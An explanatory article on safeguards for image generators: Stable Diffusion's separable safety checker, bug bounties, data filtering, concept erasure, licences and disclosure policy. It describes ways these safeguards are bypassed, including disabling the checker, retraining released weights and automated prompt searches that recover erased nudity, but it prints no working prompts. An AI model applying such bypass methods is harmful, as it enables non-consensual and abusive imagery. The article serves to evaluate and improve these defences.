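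OpenAI has since started a separate Safety Bug Bounty, also on Bugcrowd. OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks in general, but may pay for other flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and can be fixed with specific steps. A bypass of its content policy qualifies only if the researcher can demonstrate an effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI's examples of what it won't reward include rude language and information that anyone can easily find with a search engine, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

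According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's security bounty covers flaws that give users access to features or data beyond their permissions, while its safety bounty covers risks of abuse. OpenAI's teams can pass reports between the two programmes, so a researcher who chooses the wrong one doesn't necessarily get the kind of reply Jones got from Microsoft.

Under these rules, an image-filter bypass would probably have to qualify as an exception. A method for making sexual pictures of real people, like Mindgard's, could meet the requirement of direct harm, but the researcher would also have to propose a specific repair, which the failed fix suggests would be difficult. SneakyPrompt's results would be less likely to qualify because the program finds many separate prompts instead of one fault. The leak that Villa and colleagues found had an obvious repair, but OpenAI would have to decide whether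 the rewritten prompts counted as data that users had no permission to see.

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in some private programmes. In its programme on biological risks, it has doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. To earn it, a researcher must defeat a biosafety challenge that the company defined in advance. This avoids much of the difficulty with open-ended reports, because both sides know what counts as success and OpenAI can limit who takes part. The company could in principle design a similar challenge for image filters, for example with a fixed set of banned subjects and human judges. However, both examples of private campaigns that it gives for its safety bounty are about biology.

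### Mozilla's 0DIN

Researchers can also report a flaw through an intermediary. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, founded the 0Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN, in 2024 to reward people who find security flaws in generative AI models. 0DIN accepts some findings that OpenAI's general bounties exclude, including ways to get past content restrictions.

One entry from 0DIN (2025) describes such a weakness in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and rates its severity as low. An anonymous researcher disclosed the weakness on March 13, 2025, and 0DIN published the entry on September 30, more than six months later, compared with 22 days for Mindgard's report.

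## Why could the filter shipped with released weights not be fixed for everyone?

When Microsoft tightened the filter in Designer after the Taylor Swift pictures spread, the change applied to everyone who used the tool. Stable Diffusion's developers could publish a better safety checker, but they could not install it on other people's computers or make anyone run it.

Even if outsiders could only document the checker's flaws, its developers could have repaired it for many users, but there is no sign that they tried.

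### What it means to fix a filter

A complete fix has to correct the official version, reach the copies already in use, and apply even to users who would rather have no filter.

| What the fix has to do | Operator of a hosted generator | Publisher of released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the official version | Can do this | Can do this |
| Reach copies already in use | Can do this, because every copy is on its own servers | Can do this only for people who update |
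| Apply to users who don't want the filter | Can do this | Cannot do this |

A hosted generator's new filter may still have gaps, as Mindgard found with ChatGPT, but every user gets it.

Suppose 1,000 people run a model with released weights. 600 update their software regularly, 250 keep the version they first downloaded, and 150 have turned the filter off. The publisher then releases a filter that detects violence as well as nudity. The 600 get the new filter, the 250 keep one that detects only nudity, and the 150 still have none. These numbers are invented, and a publisher has no reliable way to find out the real ones.

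Stability AI both runs hosted applications and releases models for download, and its *Stable Safety* describes different safeguards for each. In its hosted applications, the company filters prompts and finished pictures, and it may warn or suspend users who break its rules. For the models it releases, it relies mainly on steps taken before anyone downloads them, such as removing unsafe pictures from the training data and attaching a licence that prohibits unlawful use. The company does not claim to filter what people make on their own machines.

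### Why the image model works without the checker

The image model and the safety checker are separate neural networks, each with its own weights. The checker runs after the image model has finished the picture, and the image model uses nothing from it. The image model does depend on the text encoder, which supplies the embedding of the prompt that steers it towards an astronaut or a horse.

Esser changed Stable Diffusion's generation script in 2022. The changed script takes the checker's code from Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library, and loads the checker's weights separately from the image model's.

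The checker also works without the image model. Replicate, which runs AI models for customers, offers CompVis' checker separately for about $0.024 a run, and customers had used it 576 times by July 2026.

Whoever runs the code therefore decides whether the checker runs. The software treats a missing check as a normal outcome. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, one version of the Stable Diffusion software returns its pictures with a list of flags marking those that are probably explicit, or with an empty value instead of the list if it could not perform the check.

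CompVis added the checker to its script in August 2022, but Boykis wrote in November that the model people downloaded directly had no safety filter. These accounts are consistent because the filter was in the program around the image model, not in the model's weights.

In October 2022, Hugging Face made the checker optional in version 0.5.1 of Diffusers. A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion thread for an online course by the teaching organisation fast.ai, told students about the change. It asked them to run the model without the checker only for experiments and research, never in a service open to the public, and warned that they might otherwise breach the model's licence. The software did not enforce this request. Keeping the checker compulsory would not have stopped people from running the model without it either, because anyone could already edit the program on their own computer.

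People who don't want the checker may have a legitimate reason. In *NSFW for chest xrays*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, a user described adding small amounts of noise to chest X-rays and having Stable Diffusion redraw them. The checker flagged two of the results as explicit at the lower noise settings and many more at a slightly higher one. Nobody in the discussion could explain why. One reply was "The safety checker is not great", and the advice that followed was to turn it off.

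Researchers also run the model without the filter to study the model itself. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) did so in *Erased but Exploitable* to test methods that alter a model's weights to stop it producing a chosen subject. If the checker had blacked out some of the pictures, they could not have told whether the altered weights or the filter had removed the content.

A publisher has no technical way to allow legitimate uses while blocking harmful ones, because a hospital researcher and someone who wants to make fake nude pictures of a classmate use the same files and program.

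### Did the developers ever change the checker?

The checker's weights file contains the 17 concepts and their thresholds, so any change to the list would appear in the file's history. The histories of the two official copies show no change to the concepts.

The first copy is in the checker's own repository, an online folder that stores a project's files and records every change to them. CompVis uploaded the weights there on August 22, 2022. As of October 2024, the only later entry was the model card, from November 2022.

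The second copy is in a folder in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 repository. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4 / safety_checker* (2022) dates the original upload to August 20, 2022. The other entries, from February 27, 2023, added the same weights in safetensors, a format that is safer to load because it can't contain hidden code. In July 2026, Hugging Face still listed the repository as last updated on August 23, 2023, according to wangdali521's *sd*, a user's list of models.

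The rule for comparing pictures with the concepts and deciding which to black out also stayed the same between the code that Boykis quoted in 2022 and version 0.32.0 of Diffusers, which Hugging Face released in late 2024. The newer version can black out pictures in an additional data format, but it still reserves space for 17 sensitive concepts and three special-care ones.

Even a small fault in the strictness setting remained, though changing one line of code would have corrected it. If a programmer raises the adjustment to 0.02, a match with a special-care concept resets it to 0.01, which weakens the filter for pictures that resemble children.

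Boykis, who had worked in content moderation, wrote that the checker's 17 concepts were "just the very start of what will eventually become a very long list". Her prediction was reasonable, because companies that moderate content usually add to their lists as they learn what the lists miss. But no one appears to have taken on the job of maintaining the checker's list.

None of the entries in these histories explains why the concepts stayed the same, but the developers did not think the filter was good. They had told Rando and colleagues that it was far from perfect. In the X-ray discussion, another user attributed the "not great" remark to "patrick", probably Patrick von Platen, the Hugging Face engineer who had contributed the checker to CompVis' script.

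One likely reason is that the developers had moved on to newer models. On November 24, 2022, three months after the public release of the original Stable Diffusion, von Platen changed a setting in the repository for Stable Diffusion 2 (patrickvonplaten, 2022, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*). The Diffusers library normally warned users when such a model had no checker, and the change appears to have turned that warning off for the new model. The next day, CompVis added the mostly blank model card for the old checker.

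Responsibility for the checker was also unclear. CompVis hosted the weights, Hugging Face maintained the code, and Stability AI presented the filter to the public. Each could reasonably have expected one of the others to improve it. This is a guess, since none of them discussed this publicly in these records, but it fits with how hard it was to know where to report a flaw.

### What a better checker could have done

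Some improvements would have been easy. Four of the 17 concepts concerned breasts or nipples, so CompVis could have replaced one of them with a concept for gore. This would have meant encoding a short phrase with CLIP, choosing a threshold, and uploading a new weights file. The existing code would have loaded the new file because the number of concepts would still have been 17.

Adding an 18th concept would have been harder. The code has room for exactly 17, so Hugging Face would have had to change the code at the same time as CompVis changed the weights. People with the old code and the new weights would have got an error instead of a stronger filter. Software developers often deal with such problems, usually by giving the new version a different name and leaving the old one in place.

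Choosing the thresholds would have been the hardest part, because a similarity threshold of 0.19 might suit a concept about nudity but not one about violence. Finding a good threshold for violence would have required pictures that people had labelled as violent or harmless.

Even a carefully chosen list would not have cured the weakness of whole-picture embeddings, which can miss a small detail in a crowded scene.

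An update could have spread quickly among people who wanted it. Programs that load a model by name from Hugging Face's site normally check for newer files at startup if they are online. CompVis' own script loaded the checker this way. If CompVis had uploaded new weights to both repositories, many users would have received them automatically.

Some people wanted a checker. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a developer asked how to add one to a newer model and was told to attach the CompVis checker from 2022. If CompVis had put a better checker in the same place, this advice would also have helped protect users of a children's drawing app from violent pictures.

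Companies that host other developers' models could also have used a better filter. Replicate's *Safety checking* says the company turns on a safety checker for images made on its website with SDXL, a later Stability AI model, or Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs, and with any version that others have derived from them. Replicate did not create SDXL or Flux, but it controls how they run on its website, so one company that adopts a better filter can protect many people who have never downloaded a model. Replicate also acknowledges that its checker can be too restrictive.

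Some people who had turned off the old filter might have used a more accurate one. The X-ray researcher had no objection to a filter for explicit pictures and removed it because it interfered with harmless work. If a new version had stopped flagging X-rays, such researchers would have had less reason to run the model unfiltered. Someone who wanted to make explicit pictures would have removed the new filter too.

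The official checker could therefore have been corrected, contrary to the claim that its flaws could only be documented. A correction would have helped app developers, hosting companies and ordinary users who did not want to see explicit or violent pictures by accident. No version of the checker could have stopped a user determined to make such pictures, because that user controlled the machine it ran on.

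### Copies that an update would not reach

Many copies of the checker are no longer connected to the official repositories. People who publish modified versions of Stable Diffusion often upload all of its components, including the checker. For example, SafeVLLMs' *SD-GPR1200-dup-pruned*, on Hugging Face, has its own safety-checker folder, which SafeVLLMs has not changed for more than a year. If CompVis corrected its own files, this copy would stay the same until SafeVLLMs noticed the correction and uploaded the new version.

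Programmers have also rewritten the checker for other software. Bumblebee, a library for the Elixir programming language, has its own version, which is designed mainly for Stable Diffusion images and uses CompVis' version 1.4 as its reference. If Hugging Face corrected the rule in its Python code, Bumblebee's programmers would have to make the same correction in Elixir.

Private accounts have uploaded further copies of CompVis' version 1.4 and the checker to Hugging Face. One copy of the checker, still online in June 2026, came with the CompVis model card, including all its blank fields.

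A publisher can't solve this by withdrawing the model. Runway, the company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed its repository from Hugging Face in 2024. By then many people had the files, and others uploaded them again under a new account name. In August 2026, a page on Hugging Face described a new conversion of version 1.5 for another software library, made from the re-uploaded repository. The person who made it had checked that the converted model gave the same numerical results as the original.

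Removing the original broke programs that loaded the model from its old address until someone changed it, so people who had paid no attention to the source of their files had to choose a new one. But Runway also lost the one place where it could have posted a warning or a better filter for those users. After a withdrawal, whoever controls the most popular re-upload decides what new users receive.

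Version 1.4 remained available from CompVis on Hugging Face, where the counter showed 449,000 downloads in the last month in July 2026, nearly four years after the model's release. A corrected checker in that repository would therefore still have reached new users in 2026. The figure doesn't measure how many people use the model, because one automated system can download the same files many times. It also doesn't measure how many copies are in use, because it excludes people who already have a copy or get one elsewhere.

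Some of these downloads probably come from research. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested version 1.4 alongside Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen 2 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. They used only version 1.4 to compare their results fairly with those of earlier methods.

Researchers in this position need the old files to stay unchanged. If CompVis had silently replaced the checker in 2023, studies from 2022 and 2026 would have tested different filters, and a lower bypass rate in the later study might have come from the new filter instead of a weaker attack. CompVis could have met both needs by making the new checker the default and keeping the old one under a version number. Hugging Face's repositories support this because they keep earlier versions of every file.

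The publisher has the most control over the first download. Hugging Face's *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines* recomm
 restricting access to some repositories in particularly sensitive cases, as an intermediate step that gives the publisher more control over how people use the model. While access is restricted, the publisher knows who has the files and can ask them to install a correction. Stable Diffusion's access was restricted in this way in August 2022, but the checker came out only at the end of that period.

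### Documentation in place of a repair

Since the filter stayed the same, users depended on documentation to learn what it missed. Most of the useful information came from outsiders.

One of the first requests for the safety checker's original concepts was issue 476 in the Diffusers library, a public question to its maintainers. Rando and colleagues cite it as the exchange in which the developers did not mention the LAION file, although a link to that file would have answered the question.

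The user who asked Hugging Face for broad hints about what the filter detected had little more success. The next person to post asked two colleagues whether they could add more information, and the discussion ended there. App developers could have learned the most important fact about the filter from a hint such as "nudity and sex only", which would not have exposed anyone to explicit words.

Rando and colleagues filled part of this gap with their paper and online notebook. A developer could upload a picture of a fight to the notebook and see that it matched no concept. But the developer first had to know about the notebook and suspect that the filter might miss violence, and someone who trusted the words "safety checker" had no reason to look for the notebook or the problem.

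The official model card would have been the natural place for a warning, but in June 2026 CompVis' card was still mostly blank and listed no contact for questions. It says that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model", but does not mention that the filter does not cover violence or that it raises false alarms.

The only performance figures on the card are OpenAI's results for CLIP on a collection of face photographs. CLIP classified gender with more than 96% accuracy for every racial group, race with about 93% and age with about 63%. These figures measure how well CLIP sorts faces into categories, not how often the checker recognises a nude picture. The low accuracy for age is only a possible reason to doubt the special-care rule, which depends on recognising children, because the checker uses a different test from the one behind the 63%. The card doesn't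 mention that rule.

The card also contains an error that would have been simple to correct. According to the card, the checker is meant for Diffusers and not for Transformers, another Hugging Face library, but the sample code at the bottom is written to load it from Transformers. On December 4, 2023, a user called Wok proposed a change to CompVis' repository titled "Fix imports", which was probably meant to correct this. The sample code was still wrong two and a half years later. A web page can be corrected for everyone at once, unlike a filter already on other people's computers, so the limits of released weights can't explain why the documentation stayed unfinished.

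Rando and colleagues had proposed a public collection of known failures in safety filters, which would be more lasting than a model card. They based the idea on CVE, a catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Companies can check the catalogue to see which of their programs need an update. An entry for the safety checker could have recorded that all copies with the August 2022 weights lacked any concept for violence. It would have applied to CompVis' files, Bumblebee's version and the private re-uploads, whoever was responsible for them.

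A catalogue entry is most useful when it directs readers to a corrected version. An entry for the checker could only have recommended adding another filter. That advice would have been enough for the programmer of the drawing app, who controlled its servers and could decide what every child using it received.

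## Did building safeguards into the model or its licence work better?

Users could turn off Stable Diffusion's safety checker because it was a separate program on their own computers. Developers have since tried removing explicit pictures from the training data, adjusting finished models so that they stop producing such pictures, and writing licences that require users to run a filter or review the results.

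### Removing explicit pictures from the training data

An image model learns what things look like from its training pictures. If a developer removes every picture of a horse before training, the model has little information for generating an astronaut riding one. Users can't turn this safeguard off, because the knowledge was never in the model's weights.

Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The data came from LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images. LAION's detector gave each picture a score, called p_unsafe, for how likely it was to be unsafe. The cutoff was 0.1, which the developers called conservative, according to the model description on Microsoft's AI platform.

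A cutoff of 0.1 is strict. If the scores were accurate probabilities, nine in ten pictures scoring 0.1 would have been harmless, so the developers were giving up many acceptable pictures to catch a few additional explicit ones.

The new version made larger and better pictures, but the company's choices were controversial, Meyer (2022) reported in the Fortune article *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*. Artnet News reported that users could no longer create explicit images, photorealistic pictures of celebrities or pictures in the style of certain artists. According to The Decoder, a moderator of the online community Unstable Diffusion objected that nobody stops artists from drawing whatever they want with a brush. One user quoted by Creative Bloq thought the model was bound to be worse in general because most of the high-quality images were gone.

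Some of these complaints were about the effects of a new text encoder. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, said the company had not removed artists' work from the data. It had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with an encoder from LAION, and the names of artists such as Greg Rutkowski no longer had the same effect in prompts, The Decoder reported. Because the company changed the encoder and the data in the same release, users' impressions of version 2.0 can't show how much they lost from the filtering alone.

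Mostaque defended the filtering by saying that no critic had explained why one model should include both explicit content and images of children. An image model can combine things it learned separately, as it does with an astronaut and a horse, so removing illegal pictures from the data isn't enough to stop it from generating new ones. Stability AI later formally committed, in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, to keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data.

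Stability AI relaxed the filter within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the differences in version 2.1, along with more data and more training. Microsoft's page also gives the 0.1 cutoff for version 2.1, but that figure probably describes the more strictly filtered data used for version 2.0.

The company kept using the method, and says it filters the training data of every Stable Diffusion version it developed alone. Black Forest Labs, a German company whose team includes people who worked on Stable Diffusion, does the same for its FLUX models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes removing several categories of nudity and pornography, as well as known child abuse images. Black Forest Labs also filtered the training data for FLUX 3 Image Klein, its newest model with released weights, according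 to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Neither company's safety report gives a threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether these filters are stricter than the one from 2022.

### What a data filter misses

Detectors miss some pictures, and in a collection of billions even a small error rate leaves many behind. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2026) examined how much this matters when developers try to remove all pictures of children from the training data, a stricter measure than the one Stability AI took.

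The researchers found that current detection methods could not remove every picture of a child from a dataset. To test the resulting models without producing anything illegal, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. Even when only a small percentage of the pictures of children remained, users could get the substitute picture with a few more attempts.

The result concerns a harmless subject, and a model may behave somewhat differently with abuse material. But it is a good reason to doubt that a developer can make a model unable to draw something just by removing most of the examples from its training data. If this kind of filtering worked perfectly, it would also stop ordinary users from making harmless images. A child using a drawing app, for example, could not get a picture of a child on a horse.

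### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, alters the weights of a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. It avoids the expense of retraining a large model from scratch.

One well-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, changes how the prompt influences the model's estimate of the noise at each step. To erase horses, a developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model and asks it for two estimates for the same noisy picture, one with the prompt "horse" and one with no prompt. The difference between them is the effect of the word. The developer then trains a second copy to give this estimate whenever the prompt is "horse":

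target = neutral − strength × (horse − neutral)

Suppose the neutral estimate for one number in the picture is 0.5 and the "horse" estimate is 0.7. With a strength of 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The word now lowers the estimate by as much as it previously raised it, so the prompt steers the picture away from horses. The developer repeats this with many noisy pictures until the weights have changed enough. Other methods redirect the word to something neutral, so a request for a horse might produce an empty field.

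Training a model to remove a concept, such as horses, changes how it responds to the chosen words but may leave much of its information about horses in place. A different description could still produce an image of a horse. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe the concept in such cases as suppressed but not fully removed.

### How well erasure held up

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues tested this early on in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2024). They used a program to alter 95 prompts associated with nudity and 250 associated with violence, all from a public collection. For most of the removal methods, the altered prompts increased the rate of inappropriate pictures by more than 30%. Some of those methods steer the model while it is making a picture and don't change its weights, so the result isn't only about erasing concepts from the model.

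In May 2026, Komaei Koma and colleagues reported a much higher success rate on models with altered weights. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and started from the 200 prompts in the same public collection that were most likely to lead to nudity. A language model proposed new wordings of each prompt and adjusted them based on the resulting pictures, with a limit of 100 pictures per starting prompt.

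Across the five erasure methods, the search recovered nudity for an average of 97.8% of the prompts. An earlier technique that required access to the model's weights did so for 56.2%. The new search used only prompts and pictures, and needed an average of 32.1 pictures per starting prompt, counting failures. MACE and Receler resisted better than the other three methods, but none was robust.

The 97.8% is the success rate of a persistent search, so the chance that any single picture shows nudity could be far lower. The researchers used an automatic classifier to judge the pictures, though not the one that had guided the search.

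All five erased models also produced some nudity from the original prompts, without any search. An ordinary user could therefore still get an explicit picture by accident, though these prompts were much more likely to cause one than a typical request.

Erasure can also make harmless pictures worse. One method, UCE, produced pictures that scored noticeably low on visual quality and on matching the prompt. When the researchers required recovered pictures to meet minimum scores on both, the success rate of attempts to recover erased content from UCE fell sharply, mostly because its pictures were poor. A developer who looked only at the lower rate might mistake this damage for better protection.

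Black Forest Labs reports better results from its version of this approach. It trained its FLUX.2 models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, and had the company Cinder test them for sexual pictures of children and non-consensual intimate pictures of real people. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, and human reviewers judged the results. The extra training reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models.

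These reductions are relative, so if an earlier version had produced violations for 100 of 1,000 prompts, a 77% reduction would leave 23 and a 98% reduction would leave 2. Black Forest Labs also says its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular models with released weights. The company commissioned the tests, and it published the comparison as rates relative to the worst model, not as the share of prompts that produced violations. The tests are still stronger evidence than an unexplained claim that a model is safe, because they used an outside tester and human reviewers.

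The difference between these results and the 97.8% doesn't show that Black Forest Labs has a better erasure method. Its models were trained on filtered data, so there was less to suppress than in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Cinder's prompts included several kinds of indirect request, but Black Forest Labs does not describe an automated search with up to 100 attempts per prompt.

### Training the content back in

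A person who has the weights doesn't have to search for a prompt, because they can train the model further on new pictures. Further training is one of the main reasons people want released weights. A shop can teach a model what its products look like, and an illustrator can teach it a style. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a version of the model made for such training. Some versions run on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, although training generally needs more.

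In 2022, Mostaque answered complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0 by saying that people who wanted explicit content could add it themselves. One user quoted by Creative Bloq told others not to worry about the new restrictions, because someone would soon make a version that could produce nude celebrities.

Black Forest Labs says its tests could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive further training. It expects undoing them to take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. This is plausible, since a model trained without explicit pictures has more to learn than one whose ability to produce them has only been suppressed, but the company gives no figures for the difference.

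The company also relies on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share modified models, to remove those intended for abuse. Removal makes them harder to find, but it doesn't affect someone who trains a model at home and keeps it or shares it privately.

Altered models can cause severe harm. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that people can train models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the children in them again. The foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. That total doesn't show how many came from models whose safeguards had been removed.

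### Stability AI's figures of 100% and 0%

In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI says it stress-tested all of its generative models for the ability to produce child sexual abuse material and found a problem in none of them.

The company tested its own models and reported the results itself. Its testers generally used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity instead of testing directly for the illegal content, reasoning that a model that can't produce the legal material is unlikely to produce the illegal equivalent. This substitute is sensible because making abuse images is a crime even when the purpose is to test a model. Before releasing Stable Diffusion 3, the company also worked with a British police unit, and it says nobody in that exercise managed to generate abuse material.

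The published summary omits how many models and prompts were tested and what result counted as a problem. Stability AI says that if testers find a harmful capability, it trains the model further to remove it before release. It is unclear whether the 0% includes models that failed at first and passed after this training. Either way, the figure covers the models as the company tested them, not copies that others have since altered.

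According to the report, Stability AI also detected no abuse material in its training data, but it had compared only a subset of the data with industry lists of known images. Such a comparison can't find abuse images that aren't on those lists.

The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse that includes Stability AI, advises companies to be clear about the method, scope and limitations of such tests. Stability AI explains the most important limitation, its use of substitute prompts, but omits the numbers readers would need to judge how demanding the tests were.

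Outside testing may become easier in Britain. The government introduced provisions in its Crime and Policing Bill to let designated bodies test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. The foundation expects to be one of those bodies.

### Licences that require a filter

A licence can require a filter even where the software can't enforce one. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to run filters to prevent "unlawful or infringing content" or to have the pictures reviewed for such content before distributing or displaying them. The filters can be their own or the company's.

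The licence also forbids users to circumvent the model's protections. The licence ends automatically if they break any of its terms, and they must then stop using the model. They also agree to cover the company's losses from legal claims caused by their failure to install a required filter. A business that wants to use the model in a product needs a different licence, but clause 4 of Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* contains the same choice between filtering and review, and the EU version does too.

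These clauses don't require a filter that would stop a gory picture of a battle, because such a picture is usually lawful and infringes nobody's rights. The programmer of a children's drawing app could therefore comply with the licence and still show children violent pictures.

Some of the company's models don't come with this duty. It released the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein] under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing* describes the licence as allowing commercial use "without restrictions". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* lists harassment and non-consensual intimate imagery among the uses the model is not for, but adds that nothing in the document restricts the licence. Black Forest Labs expects people to run its small models on their own machines more often than its other models. For this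 one, it relies on the training-data filter and the suppressed concepts.

FLUX 3 Image Klein has a new, separate licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, so the filter clause in version 2.1 doesn't automatically apply to it. The new licence allows free commercial use by people and companies with annual revenue below $5 million, according to *Немецкая компания Black Forest Labs представила ИИ-модель FLUX 3 Image Klein*, an article on the Belarusian technology site kv.by.

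Little is known about enforcement. Black Forest Labs says in *FLUX.2 dev*, its documentation for a larger model, that it may contact known deployers at random to check that they use filters or manual review. It also says it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. It doesn't name a case or say how many requests it has sent, and there appears to be no publicly known lawsuit or terminated licence over a missing filter.

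Random checks can reach a company that offers a FLUX model on its website under its own name. The company has a reason to comply, since it could lose the right to use the model and have to pay for legal claims. An anonymous person with a downloaded copy has much less to fear, because the file keeps working even if their licence ends automatically.

### What it takes to undo each safeguard

| Safeguard | What a determined user must do | What it costs ordinary users |
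|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Train the model on the missing content, or obtain a copy that someone else has trained | The model learns from fewer harmless pictures, and artists can't make lawful nudes |
| Concept erasure | Search for prompts that still work, or train the model further | Some methods lower the quality of unrelated pictures |
| Licence duty | Ignore the terms and accept the legal risk | Deployers must install a filter or review pictures, and may have to pay for claims |

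Filtering the training data is probably the hardest safeguard to undo, because the user has to supply the missing pictures. Erasing content from a trained model is easier to undo, since the model may still contain the content and a program can find it with a few dozen attempts. A licence creates no technical obstacle. This ranking is inferred from how the safeguards work, and a direct comparison on the same model could show that a careful erasure is harder to undo than a careless data filter.

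All three are harder to test than the 2022 checker was. Rando and colleagues could read the checker's rule and recover its list of concepts, but a user can't tell from a model's weights which pictures the developer left out or how thoroughly it suppressed a concept. Users therefore depend more on the developer's account, or on testers with the time and computing power to try thousands of prompts.

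For people who aren't trying to get around the safeguards, a model trained on filtered data offers some protection from the first picture, while a licence duty alone offers none until they install a filter. But a filter can cover subjects that the developer left in the data, and its owner can change it later without retraining the model. Black Forest Labs recommends using both, and says that further tests with Cinder suggested ordinary moderation could nearly eliminate the violations that remained in its models.

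## Should filter weaknesses be published, and who may test for them?

In 2022, Rando and colleagues published the concepts that Stable Diffusion's developers had hidden. Three years later, Villa and colleagues released their data on DALL-E but removed the harmful prompts. Both teams wanted better filters, and both had to weigh how much describing a weakness would help people who build products on a generator against how much it would help people who want banned pictures.

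### The case for openness

Rando and colleagues based their argument on a principle of computer security that they credit to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. The principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, because the enemy may well find out. Outsiders recovered nearly all of the safety checker's hidden list within two months of the public release.

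Secrecy also affected people who weren't trying to get around the filter, such as the programmer of a children's drawing app. Rando and colleagues concluded that the checker was probably unsuitable for products with high safety standards, and that the lack of documentation had kept developers from learning this and adding stronger protection.

The researchers also worried about censorship. An operator could add a politician's name or a protest to a hidden list of blocked concepts, and users would see only a black square. The researchers made the same complaint about DALL-E, because OpenAI had described its filter only generally, without naming what it blocked. They illustrated the concern with a tweet by Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which had released its own generator with a hidden list.

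The list recovered from Stable Diffusion's checker removed the suspicion that it blocked political subjects, since all 17 concepts were sexual. But companies do sometimes block such subjects, as Midjourney did when it banned the word "Jinping", and users can't rule this out when they can't see the list.

Rando and colleagues made five recommendations, which they addressed to developers of both released and hosted models:

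- Document how the safety measures work, so that others can improve them or adapt them to their own products.
- Publish the known weaknesses and keep the account up to date, with a public register of filter failures like those for software flaws.
- Adopt a formal security policy and give researchers a dedicated contact for reports.
- Release a new model in stages, so that a limited group can study it before the public gets it.
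- Deal with safety while designing the model, especially by removing sensitive pictures from the training data.

A staged release tests a filter only if the first group receives the filter too, which hardly happened with Stable Diffusion. The researchers thought carefully selecting training data was "likely much more effective" than any output filter, but they didn't test this. Later work only partly supports their view, because anyone with the weights can train the model to produce the excluded content again.

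### The case for secrecy

Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to an image filter. A cipher's designer can publish everything except the key, and can replace the key if someone steals it. The safety checker has no key, so its concepts and thresholds are the whole defence, and anyone who knows them can work out in private whether a picture would pass.

Someone looking for weaknesses in a hosted generator's filters has to send requests to the operator, pay for them and risk losing the account. Secrecy won't stop a determined attacker, but it makes each attempt more expensive and gives the operator a chance to notice. Villa and colleagues warn that even the delay before DALL-E refused a request could help an attacker, because it roughly showed how many filters the request had passed and an automated program could use it to improve its next attempt.

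Working prompts are riskier to publish than a general description of a weakness. Yang and colleagues distinguish between attackers who search for new prompts and those who reuse prompts that others have found. Reuse saves money and makes detection less likely, because the attacker doesn't have to query the generator repeatedly. All of SneakyPrompt's successful prompts got past DALL-E 2's filter a second time, so a reader who obtained them could have skipped the search.

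A published list also exposes readers to explicit words, which was the developers' stated reason for hiding the concepts. Putting the list behind a link with a warning solves most of this problem.

A harder problem is that some copies of a model with released weights will never get the fix, however long researchers wait before publishing. People who run the model themselves gain little from reading about the checker's gaps, since they can turn the checker off. But a website may still use the 2022 checker years later, and its visitors, who can't turn it off, can read exactly what it misses.

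These are good reasons to withhold some details, but only if the details would otherwise stay secret. The checker's list was easy to recover, and LAION had already put the words online. Honest app developers were the most likely to remain uninformed, because they had no reason to attack the filter they relied on.

The operator of a hosted generator has a better case for secrecy, because outsiders can't easily recover a complete blocklist or a threshold from refusals. It could keep those secret and still publish which subjects its filters cover and how often they fail. App developers could then decide whether to add another filter, while attackers would gain little, since they can already discover with a few test prompts that a filter ignores violence, for example.

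### Open filters and less revealing services

Villa and colleagues want more openness, but they also advise services to reveal less. They complain that "security-by-obscurity" keeps outside experts from giving OpenAI substantial feedback on its safeguards. They would prefer filters that work across products, that outside experts have tested, and that a start-up could adopt instead of building its own. Yet some of their remedies would hide from users how long a refusal took and how the system rewrote their prompts.

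Both positions fit Kerckhoffs's distinction between a published cipher and a secret key if the filter's design is public and only the information about each request is private. Disguising the timing of a refusal, for example, hides nothing useful from an honest user.

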